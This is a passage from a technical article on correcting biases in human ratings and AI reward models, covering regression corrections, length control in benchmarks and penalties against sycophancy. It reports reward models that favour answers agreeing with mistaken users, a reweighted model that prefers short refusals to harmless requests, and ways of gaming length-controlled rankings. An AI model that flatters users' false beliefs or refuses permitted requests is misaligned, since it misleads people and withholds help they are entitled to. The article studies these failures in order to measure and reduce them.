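| Theil's decomposition | A numerical judgment and an outcome for each case | Two straight-line biases from all other error | Bias tied to a cue such as length |
| BIN model | Several people's probabilities for many yes-or-no events, and the outcomes | Bias, information and noise | Biases that cancel out across questions |
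| Repeated judgments | Several judges on the same cases, with some cases judged twice | Level, pattern and occasion noise | Any error that all judges share |

A dataset with one label per pair and no outcomes meets none of these requirements.

*Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) reports an extreme case of level noise. Three people rated texts from several AI systems, and their average ratings were 2.86, 4.35 and 3.31. The raters also disagreed about which systems were better, which added a great deal of pattern noise. A test that did not account for this disagreement found clear differences between the systems, but one that treated the three raters as a sample from a larger population found none.

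Level noise cancels out of a preference label when one person judges both answers. It remains if the support company builds labels from different customers' ratings, because an answer can then win just because its customer was more generous. Pattern noise affects both kinds of label. Whether it counts as bias depends on whose judgments are averaged. If a judge always overrates long answers, averaging that judge's labels won't remove this personal bias, but averaging across a group will reduce it if other judges err the opposite way.

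Occasion noise can be substantial. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared AI answers written with and without access to their personal information. Ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again three days later and preferred the same answer in 68.0% of cases. People would be this consistent if they chose their usual favourite 80% of the time on each occasion (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). The rate was 73.9% for pairs in which they had first rated one answer "much better" and 58.6% for those rated "slightly better". With so few pairs, that gap could be due to chance, and switching to "about the same" counted as inconsistent. Still, the gap suggests that strength ratings, which developers often discard, could help identify unreliable labels.

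### How often judges agree with one another

Developers more often report agreement between different judges. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of answers. Any two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of the pairs. Fleiss' kappa, which rescales agreement so that 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect, was 0.428. It was higher for law and regulation (0.503) than for the arts (0.348).

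The paper treats 71.4% as a practical upper bound on how well a model trained on these labels can predict them, but the real limit may be higher. Suppose each expert has an 83% chance, on every pair, of choosing the answer most experts prefer. Two experts would then agree about 71% of the time, but a model that always picked the majority's answer would match a single expert 83% of the time. The limit would be as low as 71% only if the experts were unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest.

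Agreement between raters varies widely from task to task. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.967 between nine people who rated AI answers. In *Two Emojis of Difference*, the correlations were only 0.17 or 0.18, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.014, hardly better than chance. Alpha is lower partly because it counts level noise as disagreement, which correlation doesn't. Level noise is harmless in preference labels from judges who see both answers, so such a low alpha would overstate the problem for those labels.

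*Counting on Consensus* (2026) lists vague instructions, too little training and a subjective task among the possible causes of low agreement. Agreement also depends on which pairs are compared. Judges will agree far more about a good answer and a terrible one than about two decent ones, so high agreement may only mean that the comparisons were easy.

### Why agreement doesn't show accuracy

A shared bias makes judges agree more often. Suppose judges compare two equally good answers, one long and one short. Unbiased judges choose at random and agree half the time. If each judge instead has a 90% chance of picking the longer answer, two judges agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). If the answers are listed in random order and the dataset records each choice as "first" or "second", kappa is 0.64, which researchers conventionally call substantial agreement, even though it comes entirely from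 the bias.

Recording the same choices as "longer" or "shorter" lowers kappa to 0, because two people who each pick the longer answer 90% of the time would agree on 82% of pairs by chance. An analyst who suspects a particular cue can recode the choices this way to check how much of the agreement is explained by a general tendency to favor that cue. The check doesn't show whether the tendency is a mistake.

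A single judge can also be consistently wrong. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative". That person will make the same choices next month, but the choices will show which answers the person finds informative, when the developer wanted to know which ones people could act on.

Discarding judges who contradict themselves can systematically shift the results. Ghafouri and colleagues examined this in two datasets of human feedback. Removing the most inconsistent judges reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. If these judges' inconsistency had been pure noise, removing them would have left averages over many ratings roughly unchanged. The filtered verdicts may be more or less accurate, and finding out would require a criterion for harm that doesn't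 come from the same judges.

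## Regressing outcomes on judgments

Mean bias and regression bias make up 2 of the 5 points of mean squared error in the support company's immediate ratings. To remove them with Theil's optimal linear correction, the company fits a line that predicts later ratings from immediate ones, using past answers that have both. It then applies the line to new answers that have only an immediate rating.

corrected judgment = a + b × judgment

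b = r × (SD of outcomes) / (SD of judgments)

a = mean of outcomes − b × mean of judgments

For the company, b is 0.5 × 2 / 2 = 0.5 and a is 6 − 0.5 × 7 = 2.5. An immediate rating of 9 becomes 7.

To see why this slope is the best one, let b vary and always choose a so that the averages match. The mean squared error is then

(SD of outcomes)² − 2b × r × (SD of outcomes) × (SD of judgments) + b² × (SD of judgments)²

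which for the company is 4 − 4b + 4b². The lowest value is 3, at b = 0.5, and only Theil's random error remains. With b = 1 the company just subtracts the surplus point from every rating, and the error is 4. With b = 0 it ignores its customers and predicts a 6 every time, and the error is also 4. Removing the average bias alone therefore leaves the ratings no more accurate than a constant guess.

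Regressing outcomes on judgments gives a smaller mean squared error than regressing judgments on outcomes and solving that equation backwards. The second method may seem more natural because it models how an immediate rating arises from an answer's real worth. For the company, it gives 2 × rating − 8, so a 9 becomes a 10 and a 3 becomes −2. The mean squared error rises to 12 because doubling the ratings also doubles the noise in them.

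Corrected ratings run only from 2.5 to 7.5. Some customers give a 9 after a week, but the correction never predicts one because no immediate rating is reliable enough to justify it. So although corrected ratings are good guesses about single answers, they are a poor way to estimate how many customers end up delighted.

### How many past cases the correction needs

The company has to estimate the line from a sample, and a badly estimated line can do more harm than the bias. Blanc calculated the break-even point, assuming that judgments and outcomes follow a joint normal distribution and that their relation stays the same. With n past cases,

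expected mean squared error after correction = (1 + 1/(n − 3)) × random error

Correction pays when the extra error from estimating the line is smaller than the bias it removes. The smallest sample for which this holds is

n = random error / (mean bias + regression bias), rounded up, plus 3

For the company, 3 / 2 rounds up to 2, so n is 5. But Blanc's derivation assumes the averages of both ratings are known. If the company estimates them from the same sample, it needs a sixth case.

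| Past cases | Expected error, Blanc's formula | Expected error, averages also estimated |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.50 | 5.40 |
| 6 | 4.00 | 4.67 |
| 10 | 3.43 | 3.77 |
| 20 | 3.18 | 3.34 |
| 100 | 3.03 | 3.06 |

The uncorrected error is 5, so the first 20 cases provide most of the benefit. Blanc's general guide is that 10 to 20 cases are usually enough when the bias is substantial. Without mean bias, "substantial" means roughly that the standard deviation of the judgments divided by that of the outcomes differs from the correlation by more than 0.2. For the company, the ratio is 1 and the correlation is 0.5, so the bias is substantial.

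When judges are already good, the correction requires far more data and reduces error far less. If the company's users had no mean bias and their immediate ratings had a standard deviation of 1.2, the formula would require 78 cases, and the correction could at best reduce the error from 3.04 to 3. Blanc also advises larger samples where extreme values are common, because a few of them can tilt the regression line.

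These numbers are tiny by the standards of AI training, but they apply to each line separately. A developer who wants a different line for every judge needs enough outcomes for each one, and most of the support company's customers will never rate 20 answers.

### The record in forecasting

Brandon and Jarrett (1983) recommended the method, called optimum linear correction (OLC), to business forecasters in *Don't Discard A Bad Forecast; It's Cheaper To Apply OLC*. Results since then have been mixed.

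One of the larger successes is the correction of stock analysts' forecasts. In *Note on Adjustments to Analysts' Earnings Forecasts Based Upon Systematic Cross-Sectional Components* (1995), Elgers and colleagues used errors from earlier years to adjust current forecasts of company earnings, which removed a substantial part of the systematic error. Blanc's review of the field reports a sample of 6,302 yearly forecasts and a significant fall in mean squared error. The forecasts improved further when the researchers added the previous year's stock returns to the adjustment. Regressing earnings on the forecasts alone could not have produced this further improvement, because it adds no new information about the companies.

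Shaffer (1998), in *Information-Content of Forecast Errors*, found that simple adjustments helped even when the bias was only marginally significant. The data were 33 quarterly forecasts of one economic indicator by one expert, and Blanc reports that the mean squared error fell by nearly 25%. Adjustments can help in such cases because, if a quarter of the error is removable, Blanc's formula requires only 6 cases, while a significance test may need many more to detect the bias. Ilmakunnas (1990) was more cautious, advising forecasters to correct only when they are highly confident that it helps or have reason to expect a lasting bias.

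People who forecast demand for products often start from a program's forecast and change it. In *Judgmental Adjustments to Demand Forecasts*, Davydenko, Fildes and Trapero Arenas (2010) found that a considerable part of the error in the adjusted forecasts was predictable, and that correcting it improved accuracy substantially. The models that worked well used a single input, the size of the person's change. The biases were generally nonlinear.

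Goodwin's results are weaker. *Statistical correction of judgmental point forecasts and decisions* (Goodwin, 1996) points out that a manager's "forecast" may really be a decision, as when someone who fears running out of stock deliberately gives a high figure. It proposes first correcting the figure into an honest forecast, then calculating the best decision from that. In this and later work, correction improved students' forecasts in a laboratory. It also beat the experts at two of three companies, with up to 42 months of sales data, but the gain was statistically significant at only one. According to Blanc, the corrected forecasts could still have cut the cost of making too much or too little by 26–54%, depending on which mistake costs more.

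In the oldest study Blanc reviews, Moriarty (1985) corrected a single sales series covering six years. Four years showed a mean bias. Correction significantly reduced the error in two of those four, and the bias was much smaller in the other two.

Bohara and colleagues (1987) report the clearest failure. They corrected forecasts of four US economic series, including gross national product and corporate profits, and errors on new data rose substantially for all four. Blanc suggests this happened because the forecasts were already averages over 50 to 60 forecasters, so individual biases had partly cancelled, and because all four series had a clear trend.

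Croushore (2025), in *Improving Biased Forecasts in Real Time*, had similar trouble correcting professional forecasts of corporate profits as a share of the economy. The bias was clear in past data, but it varied over time, and correcting for it reduced errors significantly only when the target was the most recent revision of the profit figures. A later section covers the problem of corrections that become outdated.

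Trends can cause a different problem by hiding a bias that never changes. Suppose the support company's figures described monthly sales instead, and both forecasts and outcomes also followed the same steady growth trend, which has a standard deviation of 10. The covariance of forecasts and outcomes rises from 2 to 102, and the variance of the forecasts rises from 4 to 104. The fitted slope is 102/104, or 0.98, so the correction barely changes the forecasts, even though the forecaster still exaggerates every movement around the trend twofold.

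Blanc tested this on cash flow forecasts made by finance managers at a multinational company. The data covered six years and 175 monthly series from 41 subsidiaries. Blanc corrected the forecasts for the last twelve months, using only figures that would have been available when each forecast was due. For series without trend or seasonality, the plain correction lowered the mean squared error by 24% in the median case. For series with a trend, it raised the error by 1%, but the error fell by 8% when Blanc replaced the figures with their changes since the last known value. For series with both a trend and a yearly pattern, the plain correction made no difference, but removing both first lowered the error by 20%. For purely seasonal series, every version Blanc used made the forecasts slightly worse.

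Results varied widely around the medians, and in some series the correction sharply increased the error. Still, this is the most informative test of the group, because it covers many forecasters and includes the failures. The fitted slopes were mostly well below 1, and for steady series the corrected forecast was largely the series' own average, so much of the gain came from giving less weight to the experts' judgments.

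### Correcting a judgment or averaging it with something else

When judges exaggerate, a forecaster can also average their unadjusted judgment with a statistical forecast computed from past figures. Clemen (1989) reviewed research on combining forecasts and concluded that combining them improves accuracy for both judgmental and statistical forecasts, and that a simple average often does very well. Harvey (2005), in *Relative Merits of Different Ways of Combining Judgment with Statistical Forecasts*, advises people to take the simple average instead of using their judgment to blend the two.

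Unlike a correction, an average can add new information. Suppose the support company has a program that predicts later ratings from the text of the answer, and its predictions are unbiased with a mean squared error of 3. Suppose also that among answers with the same later rating, the program's predictions are unrelated to the customers' immediate ratings.

| Prediction of the later rating | Mean squared error |
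|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 5 |
| Corrected rating | 3 |
| Program | 3 |
| Average of immediate rating and program | 2.75 |
| Average of corrected rating and program | 2.63 |
| Regression on both immediate rating and program | 2.40 |

Averaging works better than correction here, even though it leaves in the customers' bias. Correcting the ratings before averaging adds little, because averaging with the program's moderate predictions already pulls extreme ratings towards the middle. The regression on both inputs does best, but it has more coefficients to estimate, and with few cases the added estimation error can outweigh the benefit.

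Goodwin (2000), in *Correct or combine?*, found much the same with real forecasts. Correcting judgmental forecasts helped, and so did averaging them with statistical ones, but doing both brought no significant further improvement. In an experiment in which 16 students forecast eight quarterly sales series, the average was more accurate than the students' forecasts but no more accurate than the statistical program's, except in special periods when the students had extra information. At two companies, where the forecasters presumably knew things that weren't in the sales history, the average was more accurate than both the expert's forecasts and the program's.

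The figures below come from Blanc's cash-flow study and show, for each type of series, the median change in mean squared error relative to the manager's own forecast. "Best correction" is the most successful of four versions, picked after seeing the results, so its figures slightly overstate how well correction works. The two statistical methods are damped trend smoothing, which projects the recent trend while gradually flattening it, and ARIMA, a more flexible family of models built on past values and past errors.

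| Type of series | Best correction | Average with damped trend | Average with ARIMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trend or season | −24% | −22% | −15% |
| Trend | −8% | −16% | −11% |
| Season | +3% | +85% | −16% |
| Trend and season | −20% | −19% | −30% |

Averaging beats correction in three of the four rows if the forecaster picks a suitable second forecast to average with. The 85% rise comes from an unsuitable one, since the damped trend cannot represent a yearly cycle. Correction avoids that risk because it needs no second forecast, but it does need outcomes. A simple average can be taken without outcomes, although the forecaster then cannot check whether the second forecast is any good.

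### One rising line never changes which answer wins

All of these results concern how close a judgment comes to the right number. Preference labels record only an order, and the correction leaves that unchanged. Let x(i) and x(j) be the ratings of two answers. After correction, the difference between them is

(a + b × x(i)) − (a + b × x(j)) = b × (x(i) − x(j))

If b is positive, the difference between two ratings keeps its sign after correction. The support company can reduce its mean squared error from 5 to 3, but preference labels built from the corrected ratings will be the same as those built from the originals. For example, ratings of 9 and 6 become 7 and 5.5, so the first answer is still preferred. A negative b would flip every preference, but b is negative only when higher ratings predict worse outcomes. Replacing the line with a rising curve also preserves the order of any two ratings.

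The same holds if the company corrects the reward model's scores. Under the Bradley–Terry model, replacing each score r with a + b × r gives

P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b × (r(i) − r(j))))

The intercept a cancels, like any constant added to every score, and would cancel even if each prompt had its own. The slope b changes the model's confidence. With b = 0.5, a lead of 2 predicts a win 73% of the time instead of 88%. The ranking of the answers doesn't change, so a system that generates several answers and shows the user the one with the highest score will show the same one.

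Regressing outcomes on the labels themselves doesn't help either. Suppose the company follows up a sample of comparisons and finds that the chosen answer was better 70% of the time, wherever it appeared on the screen. The regression then replaces each "A is better" with a 70% probability that A is better, and each "B is better" with a 30% probability that A is better. If judges choose A in a share p of comparisons, the average corrected label is 0.3 + 0.4p, which is above one half exactly when p is. The longer of two equally good answers, which judges picked 60% of the time in the earlier example, still comes out ahead at 54%.

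Training is affected only through the slope. In the idealised solution from the first section, with its multiplier exp(r/β) and penalty strength β, the corrected reward gives

exp((a + b × r) / β) = exp(a / β) × exp(r / (β / b))

The first factor is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it doesn't affect the final probabilities. The second is what the original reward would produce with a penalty of β / b. A slope of 0.5 therefore has the same effect as doubling the penalty.

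That does weaken the bias. In the earlier example with β = 0.2, halving the reward cuts the share of long answers from 88% to 73%. But it reduces the share of answers that deserve their extra reward just as much. And a developer who tries several penalties and keeps the best one will then choose half the old penalty and end up with the same model as before.

To change the order, a correction must treat the two answers differently, for example by subtracting something for length.

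### Where the correction still matters

Correcting every rating with the same upward-sloping line doesn't change the order of the answers. But different raters may need different lines, and then the order can change. Suppose an engineer grades a sample of answers, and the company regresses those grades on customers' ratings, separately for business customers and home users. The line is 4 + 0.5 × rating for business customers, who rate strictly, and 2 + 0.5 × rating for home users. If a business customer gives one answer a 7 and a home user gives another answer to the same question an 8, the corrected ratings are 7.5 and 6, so the first answer now ranks higher.

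Slopes can also differ between groups. Two groups might both average 7 in their ratings and 6 in the engineer's grades, but one reads carefully (a slope of 0.9) and the other rushes (0.1). The correction turns a 9 from the rushed group into 6.2 and an 8 from the careful group into 6.9, because it gives more weight to ratings that better predict the engineer's grades.

A simpler method, which needs no outcome data, is to subtract each customer's average rating. This removes generosity, but it also removes real differences if some customers received better answers. Outcomes can separate the two if they are measured on the same scale for every customer. The ratings given a week later are not, because a customer who is generous today will probably be generous next week, and a regression that uses those later ratings as the outcome will treat the generosity as accurate. The engineer's grades,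 or a record of which faults came back, would work better.

The size of a score also matters when it is compared with something other than another score. If the company wants to contact customers whose later rating is likely to fall below 6, it should contact everyone whose first rating was below 7. The same applies when training weighs the quality score against another quantity, such as a penalty for unsafe content. Suppose one answer is rated 9 with a safety penalty of 2, and another is rated 6 with no penalty. The riskier answer scores higher on the raw ratings, 7 to 6, but lower after correction, 5 to 5.5. The raw ratings exaggerated the difference in quality, and correcting them shrinks it from 3 points to 1.5 while the penalty stays at 2.

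The slope may depend on the kind of question. Immediate ratings might predict later ones well for questions about formatting, which a customer can check at a glance, and hardly at all for advice on recovering lost data. Correcting each kind with its own slope preserves the order of answers to any one question, but it changes how strongly training favours the higher-rated answers. If the slope is 0.9 for formatting and 0.1 for data recovery, the penalty for leaving the starting model is effectively nine times as strong for data recovery, so the policy moves less where the ratings carry little information. The company would have to estimate these slopes by comparing several answers to the same question. Easy questions tend to get high ratings both times, so comparing answers to different questions can push the estimated slope towards 1.

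## Correcting for a named feature such as length or agreement

A correction that uses only the rating can't change which of two answers wins, but one that also uses a cue can. Suppose the support company finds that after a week its long answers average 5.75 and its short ones 6.25. Users first rated long answers 2 points higher than short ones, and now they rate them half a point lower. Regressing the later rating on both the immediate rating and length gives

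corrected rating = 1.75 + 0.75 × immediate rating − 2 (if the answer is long)

A long answer rated 8 becomes 5.75 and a short one rated 7 stays at 7, so the short answer now ranks higher. The mean squared error falls from 3, using the best line through the ratings alone, to 2.25. The slope rises from 0.5 to 0.75 because the immediate ratings predict the later ones better among answers of similar length. A long answer now ranks above a short one only if its immediate rating is higher by more than 2 / 0.75, or about 2.7 points.

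### The same correction for pairs

For preference labels, the matching tool is a logistic regression on the differences between the two answers:

log-odds that A is better than B = b × (score of A − score of B) + c × (cue of A − cue of B)

The formula has no constant term, so swapping the answers turns a 60% chance into a 40% one, as it should. With b = 1 and c = −0.4, a long answer that leads a short one by 0.3 has corrected log-odds of −0.1, so its estimated chance of being better falls from 57% to 48%. The correction does not change the order of two answers of the same length.

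The meaning of c depends on who decided which answer was better. If an engineer decided, c measures how far the scores overrate or underrate length. If the analyst has only the judges' own choices, c measures how much length sways the judges, including any justified part of that influence. Several of the methods below use only judges' choices or a reward model's scores, so they estimate the whole effect of the cue and set it to zero.

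Researchers can also add cues to predict judges' choices more accurately, rather than to correct for bias. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) gave ten reward models extra inputs for length, refusals, toxicity and similarity to the prompt. The models' ability to tell chosen answers from rejected ones rose from below 0.74 to as much as 0.84, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Because the cues stayed in the score, the models also became better at predicting the judges' biases.

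### How large the biases are

In open datasets, the longer answer wins 56–63% of the time, a lead of 0.24 to 0.53 in log-odds. Reward models trained on such labels also tend to reward length. In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) found an average absolute correlation of 0.29 between reward and length across 33 reward models. Neither figure measures how much of the preference for length is a mistake.

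Tests with known correct answers can measure how much style affects a reward model's choices. RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, presents correct and incorrect answers in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. Wang and colleagues trained a reward model on a public preference dataset and tested it on RM-Bench. It picked the correct answer 88% of the time when that answer had the more elaborate style, 71% when the styles matched, and 42%, worse than chance, when the incorrect answer was more elaborate.

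In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models for bias toward agreement with the user, using questions with known answers. For each model, they kept only the questions it got right when the user made no suggestion, then added a suggestion.

| Reward model | Picks the user's answer when it is wrong | Picks the user's answer when it is right |
|---|---|---|
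| DeBERTa (older) | 63% | 60% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |

The researchers chose questions on which every model would score 100% in the right-hand column without a suggestion. A bias towards agreement can't explain a lower figure there. DeBERTa's 60% therefore suggests that the added text disrupted its scoring in general, and some of its 63% may have the same cause. AllenAI-Llama-8B is a clearer case of a bias towards agreement.

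For each question on which the user was mistaken, Shapira and colleagues had a language model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with public reward models. On 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. There is less evidence about the human labels themselves. Shapira and colleagues cite Sharma and colleagues, who found that people were more likely to prefer answers matching the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities.

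### Length control in model rankings

AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which a model answers 805 instructions and an AI judge compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model. The model's score is its win rate. The judge liked long answers, so developers could raise their scores by making models wordier. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, fitted a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

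log-odds of a win = model term + φ × tanh(length difference / its standard deviation) + instruction term

The model term represents the model's quality relative to the baseline, and the instruction term allows some instructions to be harder than others. The tanh function flattens out at −1 and 1, so once an answer is much longer than the baseline's, further length has little effect on the predicted chance of winning. To get the controlled win rate, the researchers set the length term to zero and averaged the predicted chance of winning over all instructions. This estimates how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

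The correction made the benchmark much harder to game. When the researchers asked the baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo, to be concise or to give as much detail as possible, its ordinary win rate against its own standard answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, while the controlled rate ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%. Several commercial models that give short answers rose in the ranking, including an older version of GPT-4 that gained 20 places.

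The ranking also moved closer to that of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between answers from two anonymous models. The rank correlation across 38 models rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although the gain narrowly missed conventional statistical significance (p = 0.07). Arena voters may overrate length too, so closer agreement with them does not necessarily mean that the AI judge's ranking became more accurate. AlpacaEval originally had no control for length because the human judgments in its data showed similar biases.

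In 2024, Arena's operators introduced their own adjustment, called style control. They add differences in length and in the number of headers, lists and bold phrases to the Bradley–Terry regression that ranks the models. Huang and colleagues found that several corrected AI rankings usually matched Arena's length-adjusted ranking better than its ordinary one.

A developer can game a regression of this kind by cutting a model's answers to a few characters wherever the model does badly. The short answers lose nearly every time, so the regression attributes the losses to length and predicts that the model would do well with longer answers. When Dubois and colleagues tried this on answers from GPT-4, the correction raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. They added a penalty on large length coefficients, which reduced the corrected rate to 12.2% and hardly affected models whose answers had not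 been manipulated.

Researchers were still using the length-controlled win rate in 2026, including to test whether their own corrections for length had worked. Testing corrections this way is partly circular, because the score is based on the assumption that models should be compared at equal length. A correction could therefore score well even if it removed a justified preference for longer answers.

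### Removing length from a reward model's scores

Huang and colleagues correct a reward model's scores after training. They treat each score as the sum of an answer's underlying quality and a bonus that depends only on its length. To estimate the bonus, they plot the scores of many answers against length and fit a smooth curve. They then subtract the curve's value at each answer's length from its score. For the support company's ratings, this method would subtract 8 from every long answer and 6 from every short one. The long answer's rating would fall from 8 to 0 and the short one's from 7 to 1, so the short answer would rank higher.

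The method needs no new labels, and correcting 300,000 scores took 30 seconds on one processor. It relies on a strong assumption, stated explicitly in the paper, that answers of different lengths are equally good on average.

The correction reduced the average correlation between reward and length from 0.29 to 0.02. Combined with a small fixed penalty per character, it raised the 33 models' scores by an average of 3.11 points on RewardBench, which tests whether reward models pick the better answer. Four models got slightly worse. Correcting for formatting instead of length raised scores by 1.86 points. Language models trained on pairs chosen with the corrected scores had length-controlled win rates about 7 to 9.5 points higher than those trained on pairs chosen with the original scores.

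*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) found that these averages can hide a length bias. It applied the length correction to five reward models, scoring many answers to each AlpacaEval instruction. Across all instructions together, the average correlation between reward and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04. But among answers to the same instruction, the four newer models favoured shorter answers after the correction, and for three of them this correlation was stronger than the original one. On a set of school maths problems, all five ended up favouring longer answers. One model's accuracy fell by 3.6 points when the researchers used it to choose the best of several solutions.

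Estimating the effect of length across different prompts can mislead because some prompts call for longer answers than others. A request for an essay may attract long answers with high scores, while a yes-or-no question attracts short answers with low ones. A curve of score against length fitted to all these answers slopes upwards even if the reward model ignores length when it compares two essays. Subtracting the curve then wrongly penalises the longer essay. Since training and selection compare answers to the same prompt, an analyst should estimate the effect of length within prompts.

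### When longer answers deserve to win

Setting the effect of length to zero is right only if length is unrelated to quality. The support company's immediate ratings can't show whether it is, because that depends on outcomes. In every row below, the immediate ratings are the same as before, and their correlation with the later ratings is still 0.5. The rows differ only in the lead that long answers have after a week.

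| Lead of long answers after a week | Length term in the regression | Error, ratings only | Error, length effect removed | Error, regression on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −2 | 3 | 2.31 | 2.25 |
| 0 | −1.33 | 3 | 2.67 | 2.67 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 3.25 | 3 |
| 2 | +1.33 | 3 | 3.67 | 2.67 |

Each error is for the best-fitting line through the inputs used. Removing the length effect lowers the error when long answers have lost their lead, but raises it when they keep a lead of more than about half a point. In the bottom row, the error rises from 3 to 3.67. The regression there adds 1.33 points for length because long answers do even better than their ratings suggest. When the later lead is 1 point, length needs no correction because the ratings' slope of 0.5 already reduces the initial 2-point lead to 1 point.

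Some reward models appear to have been overcorrected for length. Fein and colleagues took school maths problems and produced three solutions to each: a correct one averaging 171 words, a wordier correct one averaging 477, and an incorrect one averaging 184. A reward model without a length bias should choose the correct solution over the incorrect one equally often whether the correct one is short or long. The older DeBERTa model did much better when the correct solution was long. Several newer models did worse when it was long, and sometimes gave the shorter, incorrect solution a higher score. Their developers had selected the training data to remove the preference for length.

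Fein and colleagues want to ensure that length alone never makes a wrong answer score higher than a right one, but they don't try to make rewards independent of length. They feed the reward model pairs of long and short correct solutions, record its internal activations (the lists of numbers from which it computes the score), and subtract the average for short solutions from the average for long ones. The difference gives a direction in the space of activations, and they remove the part of the activations that lies along it before the model scores a new answer.

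The direction mostly reflects length because both solutions in each pair are correct. It can correct a bias toward either long or short solutions. The gaps between long and short solutions shrank for both the older and the newer models, while average accuracy on a broader test, RewardBench 2, fell only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. When the researchers used the corrected models to choose the best of 64 solutions, average accuracy rose slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%. School maths is a favourable case, though, because padding a correct solution doesn't make it wrong. In medical advice, extra detail may be what makes the advice useful.

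### Penalising agreement with a mistaken user

The same method failed for agreement. Fein and colleagues couldn't make reward models agree less with mistaken users without also making them agree less with users who were right, or causing other harm. Agreeing with a correct user usually means giving the correct answer, so a general penalty on agreement would also penalize correct answers.

Shapira and colleagues avoid this by penalising agreement only when the user is wrong. They measure the bias using mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees with the user's false belief and the other corrects it.

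mixed-pair bias = average, over mixed pairs, of the log-odds that judges prefer the agreeing answer

Under the idealised assumptions described earlier, this equals the average reward of agreeing answers minus that of correcting ones. The kind of answer that wins more comparisons can still have the lower average reward. Suppose judges prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, and only 1% of the time in the tenth, where the correction is superb. Agreeing answers win 54% of comparisons, but the average log-odds are −0.09, so correcting answers get a slightly higher learned reward on average.

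Real choices never fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly. A further theorem shows how much bias is enough to make the reward favour agreement anyway:

average reward gap ≥ mixed-pair bias − ε / (δ × (1 − δ))

Here ε is the average error in the fitted model's probabilities on mixed pairs, and all true and fitted probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. If δ is 0.1 and ε is 0.02, a mixed-pair bias above 0.22 guarantees that agreeing answers get the higher average reward.

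The proposed remedy subtracts a penalty from the reward of each answer that endorses a false belief. With r for the reward and β for the strength of the penalty on moving away from the starting model, as before, the amount is

agreement penalty = β × ln(M₁ / M₀), or zero if that is negative

M₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over the starting model's agreeing answers, and M₀ is the same average over its correcting answers. Shapira and colleagues proved that this is the smallest change that works, meaning that it produces the policy closest to the one ordinary training would give, among all policies that agree with the mistaken user no more often than the starting model does. They measure closeness by KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

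If every agreeing answer gets 0.4 more reward than every correcting one, a penalty of 0.4 cancels the bias. If half of the agreeing answers get 0.8 more and the rest get nothing extra, the average advantage is still 0.4, but the penalty needed is 0.48 with β = 1 and 0.67 with β = 0.2. The penalty must exceed the average advantage because optimisation favours the highest-scoring answers, and it does so more strongly when β is lower.

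The penalty prevents training from increasing sycophancy, but doesn't remove any that the starting model already had. If that model endorses a false belief half of the time, the corrected policy can too. The method also requires a program that detects both explicit and implicit agreement, and the policy may learn to flatter the user in ways the program misses. Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take a lot of computation, so Shapira and colleagues suggest a single value for all prompts that contain a false belief. Developers would still have to identify those prompts, and doing so reliably would require much of the ground truth that the labels lack.

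Their experiments support their explanation of the problem more than the penalty meant to correct it. They split the questions by whether the reward model scored agreeing answers higher on average, then had a language model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers per question grew, sycophancy rose on the questions where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. They didn't test the penalty, but they cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who found that subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward made the selected answers less sycophantic.

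### Reweighting the training data

A developer can also keep the reward formula and change how much each preference label counts in training. Wang and colleagues estimated how each of 74,508 labelled pairs affected a reward model's bias towards elaborate style. The developer then sets a target for the benchmark results, which determines each pair's weight.

They first trained a reward model normally and sampled many slightly altered versions of it that still fitted the data well. For each labelled pair they calculated

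susceptibility = −covariance of (error on a benchmark, error on the pair − average error on all pairs)

The researchers calculated the covariance across the altered versions. If versions that fit a pair unusually well also tend to do well on the benchmark, the susceptibility is negative, and giving the pair more weight should reduce the benchmark error. They calculated the susceptibility separately for the easy, normal and hard comparisons in RM-Bench. The correct answer has the more elaborate style in easy comparisons, the incorrect answer does in hard ones, and the styles match in normal ones. The researchers then solved for the smallest changes to the weights that would raise the error on easy comparisons and lower it on hard ones. About 5% of the weights became negative, and for those pairs they swapped the chosen and rejected answers. They then trained a new reward model on the reweighted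 data.

| Training data | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 77.4% |
| Reweighted, one target for all subjects | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 76.0% |
| Reweighted, separate targets by subject | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 73.1% |

With one target for all subjects, accuracy rose by 14 points on hard comparisons and fell by 14 on easy ones. Part of that loss was to be expected, since the original reward model had been getting some easy comparisons right only because the better answer was longer. But the correction also went too far. On harmless requests that deserved a full answer, the new model too often scored a short refusal higher, so accuracy on easy comparisons fell from 96% to 52%.

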